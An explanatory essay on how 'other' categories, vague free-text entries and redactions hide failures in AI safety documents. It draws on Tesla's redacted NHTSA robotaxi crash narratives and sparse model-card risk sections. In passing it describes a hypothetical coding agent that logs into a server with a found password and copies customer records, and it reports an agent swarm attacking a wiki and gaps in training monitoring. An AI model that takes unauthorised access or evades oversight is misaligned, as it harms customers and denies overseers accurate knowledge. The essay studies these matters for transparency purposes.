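# Catch-all and free-text categories in AI safety documentation: what they hide and how to design against it

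## How information gets lost in a structured safety document

Catch-all categories and free-text boxes hold whatever a form's designer did not list in advance. AI developers now use forms with these fields to describe the risks and failures of their systems, sometimes because the law requires it and sometimes by choice. Regulators, customers and researchers rely on these forms because few of them can examine the systems directly. If a developer files a problem under "other", describes it vaguely in a free-text box, or redacts it before publication, people outside the company may never learn of it.

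The documents come in several kinds. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, one or two pages that developers publish with each trained model, covering its intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card does the same for a model together with the safeguards around it, usually at much greater length. A frontier safety framework, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks in its most capable models, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches them. A risk report is a developer's periodic argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose.

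An incident report covers a single event. In a September 2026 post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns*, OpenAI contrasted such reports with system cards, saying the industry should settle when and how to share "misalignment incidents", and not only the misaligned tendencies of its models. Misalignment means that a system acts against what its makers intended. Later that month the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on worrying behaviour from the previous half-year. Other structured documents include training-data summaries, which describe what a developer trained a model on, and the statements of reasons that online platforms must file in the EU each time they restrict a piece of content.

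Nearly all structured safety documents mix structured fields, which accept only a fixed set of values, a number or a date, with free-text fields, which accept whatever the filer writes. Structured fields let a reader count incidents of one type or see which of two models made more errors. But they hold only what the designer foresaw, and AI systems keep failing in ways that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would use model cards to compare models side by side, yet they called their nine sections neither complete nor exhaustive, and they reserved the last, "Caveats and Recommendations", for concerns that the other eight had not covered. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to rule out misleading ones, deliberate or otherwise.

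### Why every classification has an "other"

A residual category is the option for whatever fits none of the named options, such as "other", "unknown" or "not specified". In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of how classifications shape institutions, Bowker and Star counted seven on one author's computer, including folders named "misc." and "fun". In *Enacting silence* (2007), Star and Bowker define the term as covering whatever a given classification system cannot formally represent.

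Designers base a form's options on cases they have already seen, so eventually a case fits none of them. If the form has no "other" option, the person filling it in must pick a wrong answer or leave the case out. When nothing else fits, "other" is the honest choice because it records uncertainty that a precise label would hide.

A residual category is also the easy choice for someone in a hurry. Bowker and Star follow the problem through the history of the International Classification of Diseases, the list that states use to record illness and causes of death. Berlin doctors at the start of the twentieth century disliked giving details of their patients' illnesses, and one table of 14,640 bronchitis cases had 1,571 under "acute", 225 under "chronic" and the remaining 12,844 under bronchitis with no qualifier. The residual share, which is the proportion of all entries under residual categories,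 was about 88 percent.

American delegates once proposed deleting ill-defined entries such as "children's convulsions" from the disease list. The committee behind the list refused because it thought the deaths would then move to "unknown causes" and discredit the statistics. So a small "other" category sometimes means only that vague cases have been recorded under more respectable names.

Counting can also hide rare but important cases, which matters more for safety than for a common illness like bronchitis. Statistical agencies usually give a category its own name once enough cases fall under it. In *Residual Categories* (2010), Star looked at the standard list of occupations for Australia and New Zealand, which had 77 "not elsewhere classified" codes for jobs too rare to matter numerically. She pointed out that this rule makes "Prime Minister" a leftover, and that a disease list built the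 same way would make a case of bubonic plague one too. She also discussed AIDS at more length. Doctors first associated the disease with gay men, and patients who didn't fit that description, such as people who had received blood transfusions, stayed in the "unknown" group for several years. Those few patients were the evidence that the disease also spread in other ways. A new kind of AI failure is likely to appear first as one or two odd cases in the catch-all category, which analysts have the least reason to check.

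### Four routes to the same gap

An invented case shows how a fact can get lost. A company tests an AI agent that writes software. The agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to log in to a server that nobody had given it access to, and copies some customer records. An engineer notices three days later and shuts the agent down. The company knows all of this and has a form to fill in.

Suppose the form's menu for event type offers "harmful output", "service failure", "privacy complaint" and "other", and the company picks "other". A regulator who tallies the year's incidents will count this one with billing errors and duplicate entries, and will have no reason to look at it first. The company has done nothing wrong, because the menu had no better option. If the menu had included "unauthorised access", choosing "other" would have been misfiling, which means putting an entry in a residual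 or milder category when a more specific or more serious one fits. Choosing "service failure" would also have been misfiling, and harder to catch, because nobody checks a named category for entries that belong elsewhere.

A break-in can go unnoticed when the form has an open box for unexpected behaviour. The company may write that the agent "behaved unexpectedly in its test environment, which the team has since addressed". This is true, but it doesn't mention a password, a server or customers, so a researcher who searches a thousand such reports for break-ins will not find it.

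The company might instead write a full account and redact most of it, removing text from the public version that a regulator or reviewer may still see. Public readers at least know that something is missing and roughly how long it is, and there may be a good reason for the gap, such as that the old password still works. Much depends on who decides what to redact. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, describes an arrangement in which the developer has a limited time to point out errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. A year earlier, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written policies of 12 companies and found that none committed to letting outsiders write up their evaluations without suppression.

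Finally, nobody may be required to report the event. A closed list is a set of reportable categories with no residual option, so an event that fits none of them need not be reported. If the law covers only deaths, injuries and large property losses, a company can leave any other event unreported without breaking the law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a closed list. Its clause on deceptive models excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, and it applies only where the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI systems that break their rules, concludes that nearly every incident it discusses appears to fall outside the statute's definition, though it leaves the legal question of individual cases open. Events can also go undisclosed where no list exists. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed an attack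 by a swarm of its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters had broken the story, and then argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events.

How much an outsider can learn about missing information depends on how it was lost. An investigator can count and sample entries filed under "other". The author of a vague sentence might answer a letter, and redacted text still exists in the original document. An event that nobody had to report offers none of these options. Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for offences that never reach the record, and *Deviant Machines* applies it to AI. The developer's own count may also be too low. In the training runs behind two of OpenAI's reported cases, the company's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples.

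### The unravelling argument

A well-known argument from economics suggests that gaps in a safety document should not matter much. If readers treat every gap as bad news, developers with good news will fill it, and only those with the worst news will leave it open. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom worked out the argument in 1980 and 1981.

Six developers run the same safety test. Their scores are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Each developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't lie, because anyone can check a published score. Every developer wants readers to think as well of it as possible. Readers know the six scores but not which developer got which.

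Suppose readers first assume that a silent developer is average, at 2.5. The developers at 3, 4 and 5 publish because they are better than that. Readers then realise that only the developers at 0, 1 and 2 can still be silent, so they lower their guess to 1. The developer at 2 is now better off publishing, which lowers the guess to 0.5, and so the developer at 1 publishes too. Readers can then infer that a silent developer is at 0, and every developer except the worst has disclosed without being legally required to.

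The argument holds only if readers follow every step of the reasoning. If half of them stop at the first step and always guess 2.5 for silence, while the other half know that only developers with 0 or 1 are silent and guess 0.5, the average guess is 1.5. A developer with a score of 1 then does better by saying nothing, so the process stops. Readers must also be sure that a silent developer has a score to hide, since one that never ran the test would have nothing to disclose.

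Vagueness does more damage than either of these. If developers can publish any true range instead of an exact score, a developer with a 2 can announce "between 2 and 5". A fully sceptical reader assumes the bottom of the range and correctly guesses 2. A trusting reader takes the middle and guesses 3.5, but would have guessed 2.5 after silence and 2 after the exact score. The range therefore gets the developer a higher guess from trusting readers than either alternative would, and loses nothing with sceptical ones. The same holds for the developers with 1, 3 and 4.

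A vague sentence in a free-text box hides information as the range does, but it sets no limit on how bad the truth could be. A sceptic who reads "between 2 and 5" can assume the worse end of the range, whereas "behaved unexpectedly" could describe anything from a formatting glitch to a theft of customer data. A reader who assumed the theft each time would have to condemn every developer that uses the phrase, including careful ones. Because this scepticism can't distinguish good developers from bad ones, it gives the good ones no particular reason to be precise. Readers who have learned to distrust blank boxes may also overlook the problem because this one is filled in.

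### Vague disclosure in the laboratory

In *Spin Doctors* (2021), Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann used almost exactly the same game to test whether real people fall for this. They brought 158 people to a laboratory in Munich and made each one a sender or a reader for all 15 rounds. In every round, the sender privately saw a number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and then faced a new, randomly chosen reader. Senders earned more when the reader guessed high, and readers earned more when they guessed accurately. Under the flexible rule, used with 80 participants, senders could give any range that contained the true number or say nothing. Under the precise rule, used with the other 78, senders could give only the exact number or say nothing.

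Under the flexible rule, senders readily gave vague ranges. Those holding a 3 most often sent "3 to 5", those holding a 4 most often sent "4 to 5", and those holding a 2 had mostly settled on "2 to 5" by the sixth round. The precise rule led to less disclosure because people with low numbers stayed silent. Senders disclosed something 51.5 percent of the time under the precise rule, compared with 75 percent under the flexible one.

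One group of readers guessed at or near the bottom of the range, which is optimal in theory, and the other guessed the midpoint. On a scale from 0 (the bottom of the range) to 1 (the top), the average guess under the flexible rule was about 0.25, while the true numbers averaged 0.13. With practice, the average guess fell from 0.32 in the first five rounds to 0.19 in the last five, which was still too optimistic.

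Requiring precise messages helped the readers whom Deversi and colleagues classed as naive, about 43 percent of the total. Their guesses came about a quarter of a point closer to the truth. Across all readers, the gain was 0.06 of a point, which is indistinguishable from chance. It rose to 0.16 and became statistically significant only when the researchers excluded the 30 percent of rounds in which senders had not played the strategy that theory predicts, a restriction they chose after the fact. Their defence is reasonable, since a handful of senders with a perfect 5 had inexplicably said nothing, nearly all of them under the rule requiring precision, and a firm with lawyers and marketers would not make that mistake. Still, the experiment is much better evidence that vague messages mislead a good share of readers than that banning vagueness leaves readers as a whole better informed.

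People who read safety documents for a living are presumably warier than laboratory volunteers, but they may never find out what a phrase like "behaved unexpectedly" in an incident report stood for. The Munich readers learned the true number after every round, which is probably why they improved. Jin, Luca and Martin, in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), used a simpler game in which senders disclosed good news and withheld bad. They found that many readers trusted silence too much when they did not get repeated feedback.

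Deversi and colleagues caution that an organisation sometimes writes vaguely because it does not know the exact answer, and that requiring a precise one would make readers overconfident.

### Three questions and four causes

A vague entry can be an attempt to mislead or an honest answer, and the wording alone rarely shows which. It helps to ask whether the document had a more specific place for the fact, whether the filer knew the fact at the time, and whether it would have changed a reader's view.

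If the company with the runaway coding agent chose "other" from a menu that lacked "unauthorised access", the cause is poor form design, and whoever wrote the menu should fix it. If it filed on the first day, before the engineer had found the login, the cause is real uncertainty, and readers should look for a later correction. Justified confidentiality is the likely explanation if the company withheld the server's name because others could still break in, told the regulator, and left the rest of the account readable. Concealment means that the company knew the fact, had a proper place to report it, and kept it from people whose judgement it would have changed. The last condition excludes the many unimportant details filed under "other".

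Information can also be lost for more than one reason at once. A company that would rather not be specific can take advantage of a badly designed menu, and one with a sound reason to black out a sentence can black out the paragraph around it too. Some forms make it easier than others to tell these causes apart. Star's list of the residual options in ordinary surveys includes "don't know", "refused to answer" and "none of the above". These mean very different things, but readers can't tell which one applied if a form combines them into a single "other".

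Concealment is the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on what the filer knew, and the document seldom records that. The evidence tends to come from elsewhere, such as a fuller version filed with another authority, or staff who talk. In the wiki case, Fortune reported that unnamed OpenAI employees had told Reuters that they had known of the attack for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them, and its public statement did not include the date it learned of the attack.

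## Tesla's redacted crash narratives in the US federal crash database

In May 2026, Tesla released its accounts of 17 robotaxi crashes, all of which it had redacted for most of a year. The release gave readers a rare chance to compare a redacted safety record with its full text. Tesla had filed the accounts with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency responsible for vehicle safety. Rival robotaxi companies had filed the same form without redacting their accounts.

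### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA has collected these reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order, a legal demand addressed to named companies. There are 106 of these companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the scheme. The version in force since June 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers two technologies. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver must pay attention the whole time. Tesla's Autopilot and the "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software that Tesla sells to car owners are both driver-assistance systems, despite the latter's name.

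A company must report a crash if either technology was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The report is due within five days of the company hearing about the crash, even through an unverified allegation. For automated driving systems, companies must also file monthly reports of crashes that only damaged property, if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. If the damage is smaller, they must report the crash only if their vehicle hit something, not if another driver ran into it.

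Most of the form consists of structured fields. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the agency's guide to its data files, lists the allowed values for the form used until June 2025, which NHTSA has since shortened. For what the vehicle hit, a company could choose values such as passenger car, SUV, bus, cyclist, animal, pole, tree or "Other Fixed Object", or "Other, see Narrative" if none fitted. The fields for the type of operator, the road surface, the lighting and the other party's movements also had the "Other, see Narrative" option. The field for the type of automation had only three values: driver assistance, automated driving and "Unknown, see Narrative".

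The narrative is the form's free-text account of the crash. The option "Other, see Narrative" is a sensible way to handle a residual category, because a company that picks it can explain its answer there. But a company may claim three fields as confidential business information: the narrative, the software version, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (the roads and conditions for which the company designed the system). If a company picks "Other, see Narrative" and then redacts the narrative, the public learns only that none of the listed options applied.

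NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency's public charts leave out every report with "Unknown, see Narrative" in the automation type field, which makes these crashes even easier to miss. The charts cover either automated driving or driver assistance, so these reports have no obvious place in them. They remain in a separate data file labelled "Other", which readers have to know to check.

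To claim confidentiality for a narrative, a company ticks a box and puts square brackets around the words it wants to protect. The software replaces those words in the public version, but NHTSA keeps the full text, much as a reviewer may see passages that an AI developer has cut from its published risk report. The company must also send a letter with supporting arguments and a certificate. NHTSA tells companies that claims should be "narrowly tailored", and it deliberately does not insert the brackets automatically, so that someone has to identify the sensitive words. However, the procedure does not prevent a company from bracketing the entire narrative. Even if the claim is weak, the text is hidden from the time the company files it until the agency's chief counsel rules on it. A redaction notice does not mean that anyone has ruled on the claim, according to the data guide.

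### What the 17 narratives added

Tesla tested its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, from the summer of 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. In the federal database's public file, the same redaction notice replaced every Tesla narrative. While the narratives were still redacted, Noah Washington, a journalist at Torque News, compared Tesla's reports with those of other operators. Waymo had filed 697 reports, often with narratives of more than 200 words. Avride had filed 41 and Zoox 32, also with details of what happened.

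Tesla then filed updated versions of its old reports without the confidentiality claims. *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, from the electric vehicle news site Electrek, describes 17 crashes that happened between July 2025 and March 2026. Washington had counted 18, but the two lists differ by more than one crash, because his includes four collisions with SUVs and Electrek's has two. NHTSA's files can contain several reports on the same crash, which may account for some of the mismatch.

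Sorting Electrek's 17 by object and speed, which the public could already see, and then by what Tesla disclosed in May gives four groups.

| Object and speed in the open fields | Crashes | What the narrative added |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla at 0 mph; a car, SUV, pickup, bus, pedicab or motor scooter | 6 | The Tesla was waiting at a light, stop sign or intersection, and the other party ran into it |
| Tesla at 2 to 27 mph; an SUV, a car or a dog | 3 | The SUV hit the Tesla from behind, the car reversed into it, and the dog ran into the road |
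| Tesla at 1 to 18 mph; a pole, a truck, a trailer hitch or another fixed object | 6 | The automated system was driving and hit something stationary, in one case after a puncture |
| Tesla at 8 or 9 mph; a fixed object | 2 | A remote operator was driving |

In nine of the 17 crashes, someone or something else ran into the Tesla, including a dog in one case. That count probably understates how often other road users were responsible, because the order exempts low-cost collisions in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi. Electrek, which had criticised the redactions for months, said it had always suspected that other drivers caused many of the crashes.

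A careful reader could have guessed much of this before seeing the narratives. Tesla reported a speed of 0 mph for both the cyclist and bus crashes, so the other party probably hit the Tesla. Washington, however, wrote that nobody could assess these crashes without the narratives, and he wondered whether the car had failed to detect a cyclist in a bike lane. The narratives confirmed that a pedicab had clipped the mirror of a Tesla waiting at a red light, and that a turning city bus had sideswiped another. The table may understate what the unredacted fields revealed, because the form also records how the Tesla was moving before the crash and where it was damaged.

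The narratives made more difference to the five crashes under "Other Fixed Object", a residual category. They only partly supported Washington's suspicion that these crashes might point to a weakness in Tesla's camera-based system. Washington suspected this because investigators had previously questioned how well the system detected stationary objects, and the suspicion was fair given the public data. In two of the five crashes, a person was driving remotely. In a third, uneven pavement punctured a tyre and the car touched a curb as it pulled over. In the other two, the automated system hit something it should have avoided: a metal chain across a parking lot entrance and a curb behind a parking space. Similar mistakes appeared under other headings. The system reversed into a wooden utility pole, caught a mirror on a parked tow truck and clipped a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street.

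### The two crashes with a remote driver

In July 2025 a robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and would not move. The safety monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control, steered left over a curb and drove into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove straight into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

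The public fields for both crashes were accurate but misleading. Tesla had marked the automated system as "Verified Engaged" in all its robotaxi reports, and Washington took this to mean, as most people would, that the system was controlling the car at impact. Under the order, however, a system counts as engaged if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it can count even when a human took over and drove the car into a fence. Anyone counting failures of Tesla's software would have included two crashes that were its staff's failures. The distinction matters for safety because a software update will not fix poor operator training or a poor video link.

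A structured field could have shown that a remote operator was driving, but the operator-type field on the form in use until June 2025 would have been little help. It had values for a remote person and for a combination of in-vehicle and remote people, but the definition of "remote" covers anyone outside the vehicle who is *capable* of driving it or assisting. A robotaxi with an operator on standby would get the same value as one that an operator had just steered into a barricade. In practice, the public could find out who was driving only from the narrative.

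Tesla seems to have left its robotaxi narratives unredacted since May. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online incident registry, reproduces a September 2026 report from Dallas, including a readable narrative. The report lists the crash as a collision with another fixed object, which few people would guess meant a pothole. According to the narrative, the car drove over one at about 29 mph with two riders on board, one of whom later claimed to have sought medical care.

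### Tesla's argument for confidentiality

Tesla had argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if its crash data became public, because competitors could use the data to judge how well its automated driving was progressing. This argument has some merit, since someone with hundreds of detailed narratives, each tagged with a software version, could see which problems a company had solved and which kept coming back. NHTSA made the narrative field eligible for redaction, so it accepts in principle that a narrative may contain trade secrets.

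But Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility compete in the same market and published their accounts. Washington adds that a narrative describes what happened on the road and does not explain how the software works. Tesla's 17 accounts support his point. They mention red lights, curbs and reversing cars, and their most technical detail is that one car with a flat tyre began a "minimal risk condition maneuver", industry jargon for bringing itself safely to a stop. If any account contained a trade secret, Tesla could have bracketed that phrase and left the rest public.

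Others made the same complaint about the scheme as a whole. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who had advised NHTSA, told a congressional subcommittee in 2023 that the redactions appeared to go beyond confidential business information. Consumer Reports, in its May 2026 *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, accepted that some technical details deserve protection but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, count as confidential.

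Tesla hid a surprising amount of good news. The unravelling argument predicts that a company will disclose good news because readers assume the worst about whatever it withholds. Sceptics did assume the worst about Tesla, and Electrek called the secrecy a "self-inflicted wound". Tesla may have redacted everything because partial disclosure would have been revealing. If it had released only the nine accounts in which someone else ran into its car, readers would have inferred that the other eight were less favourable. With all of them redacted, readers couldn't tell which accounts were damaging. But a legal department that redacts everything out of habit would leave the same record, and no public evidence shows which explanation is right. The episode does show that a redaction is poor evidence that the narrative is damaging.

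### Crashes with driver assistance

The new openness does not cover the cars Tesla sells. According to Electrek's investigation *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, the company has filed nearly 4,000 driver-assistance reports and redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of them. It also withholds the software version and the operational design domain in virtually all of them, so it claims confidentiality for every field where the order allows it. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

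The number of reports keeps rising. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of all such reports, but that share is weak evidence about whether its cars are more dangerous. NHTSA does not collect mileage, and Tesla's cars send crash data back to the company, while some other manufacturers depend on customers to tell them and so have fewer crashes to report. Consumer Reports describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later and of the other after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company.

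Electrek's journalists have recovered some of the missing information by matching federal reports to local news. The unredacted fields include the city, month, vehicle model, speed, and time of the crash in Coordinated Universal Time. The journalists convert this to local time, compare it with the time police gave, and check that no other fatal crash that month fits. By mid-October they had matched nine fatal crashes that the press had covered as ordinary accidents. In eight of them, Tesla had marked its system as "verified engaged". In Moraine, Ohio, local outlets had reported that "a sedan" killed a motorcyclist and never identified it as a Tesla.

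The details that surfaced this way can still leave the cause of a crash unclear. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* describes a Model 3 that left a street in Clute, Texas, in May 2026 and hit a disused swimming pool, killing the driver. Police thought he had probably had a medical episode, and neither they nor the local press mentioned a speed or a driver-assistance system. Tesla's report gave a speed of 104 mph and confirmed that a system was engaged. The software might have contributed to the crash, or the recorded speed might be wrong. Electrek also suggests that the driver fell ill and pressed the accelerator while the system was on, which would be consistent with both accounts. Because Tesla redacted the software version, the public cannot tell whether the car was running Autopilot or FSD.

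Federal investigators have examined at least one other case in which the driver overrode the system, a crash where a Model 3 hit a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. "Engaged" is no better evidence of cause here than it was in the robotaxi reports, and under the order the term even covers a failed attempt to switch the system on.

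Two of the matched crashes are harder to attribute to the driver's use of the pedals. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit a Model 3 that had stopped in a live interstate lane, and state troopers could not explain why it was there. A few weeks later, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, at three in the morning, and a vehicle hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died, and in each case Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged at 0 mph. That speed suggests a robotaxi waiting at a red light was not at fault, but on a freeway the stop is what most needs explaining. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported that Tesla had redacted the reasons. The system might have braked for no reason, or it might have brought the car to a halt while the driver was unresponsive. These possibilities call for very different remedies, and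 the public would expect to learn from the narrative which one occurred.

Electrek openly argues that Tesla should stop redacting, and its nine crashes are far from representative of the nearly 4,000 reported. All nine were fatal and had enough press coverage to be matched to reports in the database. Electrek also accuses Tesla of choosing when to be confidential, citing a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, where the company released details that put the blame on the driver. One example doesn't show that Tesla does this regularly, but if it did, its silence about other crashes would be more suspicious than its blanket redaction of the robotaxi reports.

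### What NHTSA can see and what it has done

NHTSA's investigators receive the full narratives, so they can still look for defects. But the redactions limit what researchers, insurers, state governments and other outside users can learn from the data. Texas and Virginia both raised concerns about the published data in 2026, and NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from giving confidential business information to third parties, including states.

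NHTSA itself has had trouble with a vague entry from Tesla. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent that September, asked about more than 100 reports, many of them on crashes that had happened several months or more before Tesla filed. The reporting deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash, and the form has a field for how the company found out, with options such as telematics (data sent by the car), law enforcement, media and "other". For some of the late reports, Tesla had chosen "other" and written "Internal Data Process Review". This entry doesn't show what prompted the review or when anyone at Tesla first knew of the crash. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain each of these entries and to give the date an employee first learned of each crash. Electrek reported in October 2026 that Tesla was still under investigation over its reporting.

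NHTSA has so far changed nothing about redaction. In May 2026 it answered 14 public comments on the order, several of which raised confidentiality or the reliability of the published data, and decided to keep the order as it was. It said it would continue to review what companies had marked as confidential to see whether it could release more. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) still described federal records with the key passages missing. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and if it publishes a draft, the public may get another chance to object to what companies can redact.

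## Limitations and risk sections in model cards, system cards and vendor fact sheets

Most developers who share an AI model have no duty to write about its risks, unlike Tesla, which had to write its crash narratives before it could redact them. On Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, nearly all developers write nothing about risks. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 2.6 million public model pages there in February 2026. Each page holds a model's files and, if the developer wrote one, its model card.

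### Which sections developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analyzed all 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022, using keywords to detect the standard sections. About 74 percent of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4 percent had one on limitations and 15.4 percent had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39 percent of cards had a limitations section. One of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each took 40 minutes on average, so writing time is probably not the main obstacle. Testing a model for bias or misuse takes much longer, and a developer who hasn't done it has less to write.

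By July 2024 the platform had 461,181 cards. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, searched them for any section on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or safety. They found that 64,116 cards, or 14 percent, had such a section, but about 85 percent of those sections had no real content. In 52,983 cards the developer had left the default template's request for risk details unchanged. Only 9,668 cards, about 2 percent of all cards, described any risk, and many of those were copies of one another. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model often reuse its risk section. This can be reasonable, since an adapted model may inherit the original's flaws, but further training can also add new ones.

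In the October 2022 data, only 367 cards had an empty risk section. The template seems to have produced tens of thousands of headings but little text under them. It also makes documentation harder to measure, because a keyword search for "limitations" now finds the heading even when the section is empty.

Later studies with other samples and scoring rules also found risk sections emptier than other sections. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 subjects, marking each subject as detailed, mentioned only or absent. Over 90 percent of the cards covered architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 percent covered safety evaluation and about 60 percent covered bias, many of them superficially. These shares are far higher than those Rao and colleagues found, presumably because the 100 selected cards were better than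 the average card in a sample of half a million.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) checked about 98,000 models for the fields of a machine-readable inventory. It found training datasets for 39.4 percent of the models, technical limitations for 16.7 percent, a safety risk assessment for 9.8 percent and intended use for none. Some of these gaps probably come from the extraction software, since Liang and colleagues had analysed many sections on intended use. Inconsistent headings make such mistakes likely. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documents they reviewed, including 97 for information about how to use a model.

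Popular models tend to have fuller cards, so a typical user sees better documentation than these averages suggest. But *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,013 cards and found that those for text-generation models, by far the most common kind, were slightly less complete than the rest. Even good cards leave out the same topics. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards, five of them taken from cards that earlier studies had praised, with 43 ethical requirements drawn mostly from published guidelines. All ten explained the data or the evaluation, but hardly any covered security or privacy. The paper suggests that the original model card proposal may be partly responsible, because it treated ethics as a vague heading at the end.

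### Sentences that are true of any model

A heading such as "Limitations" or "Bias and risks" sets no minimum for what a developer writes under it. The catalogue that Rao and colleagues compiled from the cards includes these two entries:

| Generic | Specific |
|---|---|
| "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models" | "biases toward anime female characters" |

The generic entry is true of every large language model, so readers learn nothing new from it. It doesn't identify the issues, how often they occur or which uses they affect. It is also safe for a developer to write, because nobody could show that it is wrong. The specific entry gives someone building an illustration tool something to check, and a user could disprove it.

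Generic entries can still be honest. A hobbyist who adapted a language model over a weekend may know only that such models make mistakes. Even then, "Not tested for bias" would be more useful, because readers would know that the developer had no results. They can't learn that from a generic warning, which a developer could write after running many tests or none.

Disclaimers can also fill a limitations section. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers, such as "not intended for production", in 89.2 percent of the completed limitations sections for the 100 most downloaded models. A disclaimer discourages certain uses and may protect the developer if people go ahead anyway, but readers can't learn from it how the model fails.

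Developers also write little about deliberate misuse. It accounted for 4 percent of the risks in the cards but more than 22 percent of the harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. News coverage probably favours scams over less visible technical faults, so the true gap may be smaller. The entry for one text-to-video model was "outputs realistic faces", which describes a capability without naming a harm. Rao and colleagues point out that fraudsters have used fake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada, and that such a broad entry doesn't help anyone prevent this kind of fraud.

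### Why a blank section is hard to interpret

These counts cannot show whether a developer knew more than it wrote. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), on child sexual abuse material, examined the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Among those with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine and several others had no public card. The paper warns that developers may have safeguards they have not documented, and a company might have good reasons not to publish exactly how its filters work.

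A fully completed card is ambiguous too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common layer for reporting test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of good testing, when the score measures only whether they filled in the fields.

### What vendors tell public buyers

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) investigates why answers are vague by asking the people who write them, at companies that sell AI systems to local governments in the United States. The companies use a form called the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open questions, each with a free-text box. It was created by the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. Two researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit.

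| Score | What the vendor disclosed | Training data | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant, or reassurance without specifics | 22 | 21 or 22 |
| 2 | General information, or results without a method | 10 | 17 or 18 |
| 3 | Specific data and methods, with results for testing | 7 | 0 |

More than half the vendors got the lowest score on both subjects, whichever of the paper's two slightly different counts for testing is used. Vendors did best at describing what the product was for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. This resembles the pattern on Hugging Face, where people describe what they built more readily than how it might fail.

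One company sold software that detects objects in city streets. In the box for describing its training data, it wrote that its datasets were "collected with proprietary methods" and exceeded "industry best-practice standards". A city official reading this can't tell where the images came from, how many there were or whether they included streets like the city's own.

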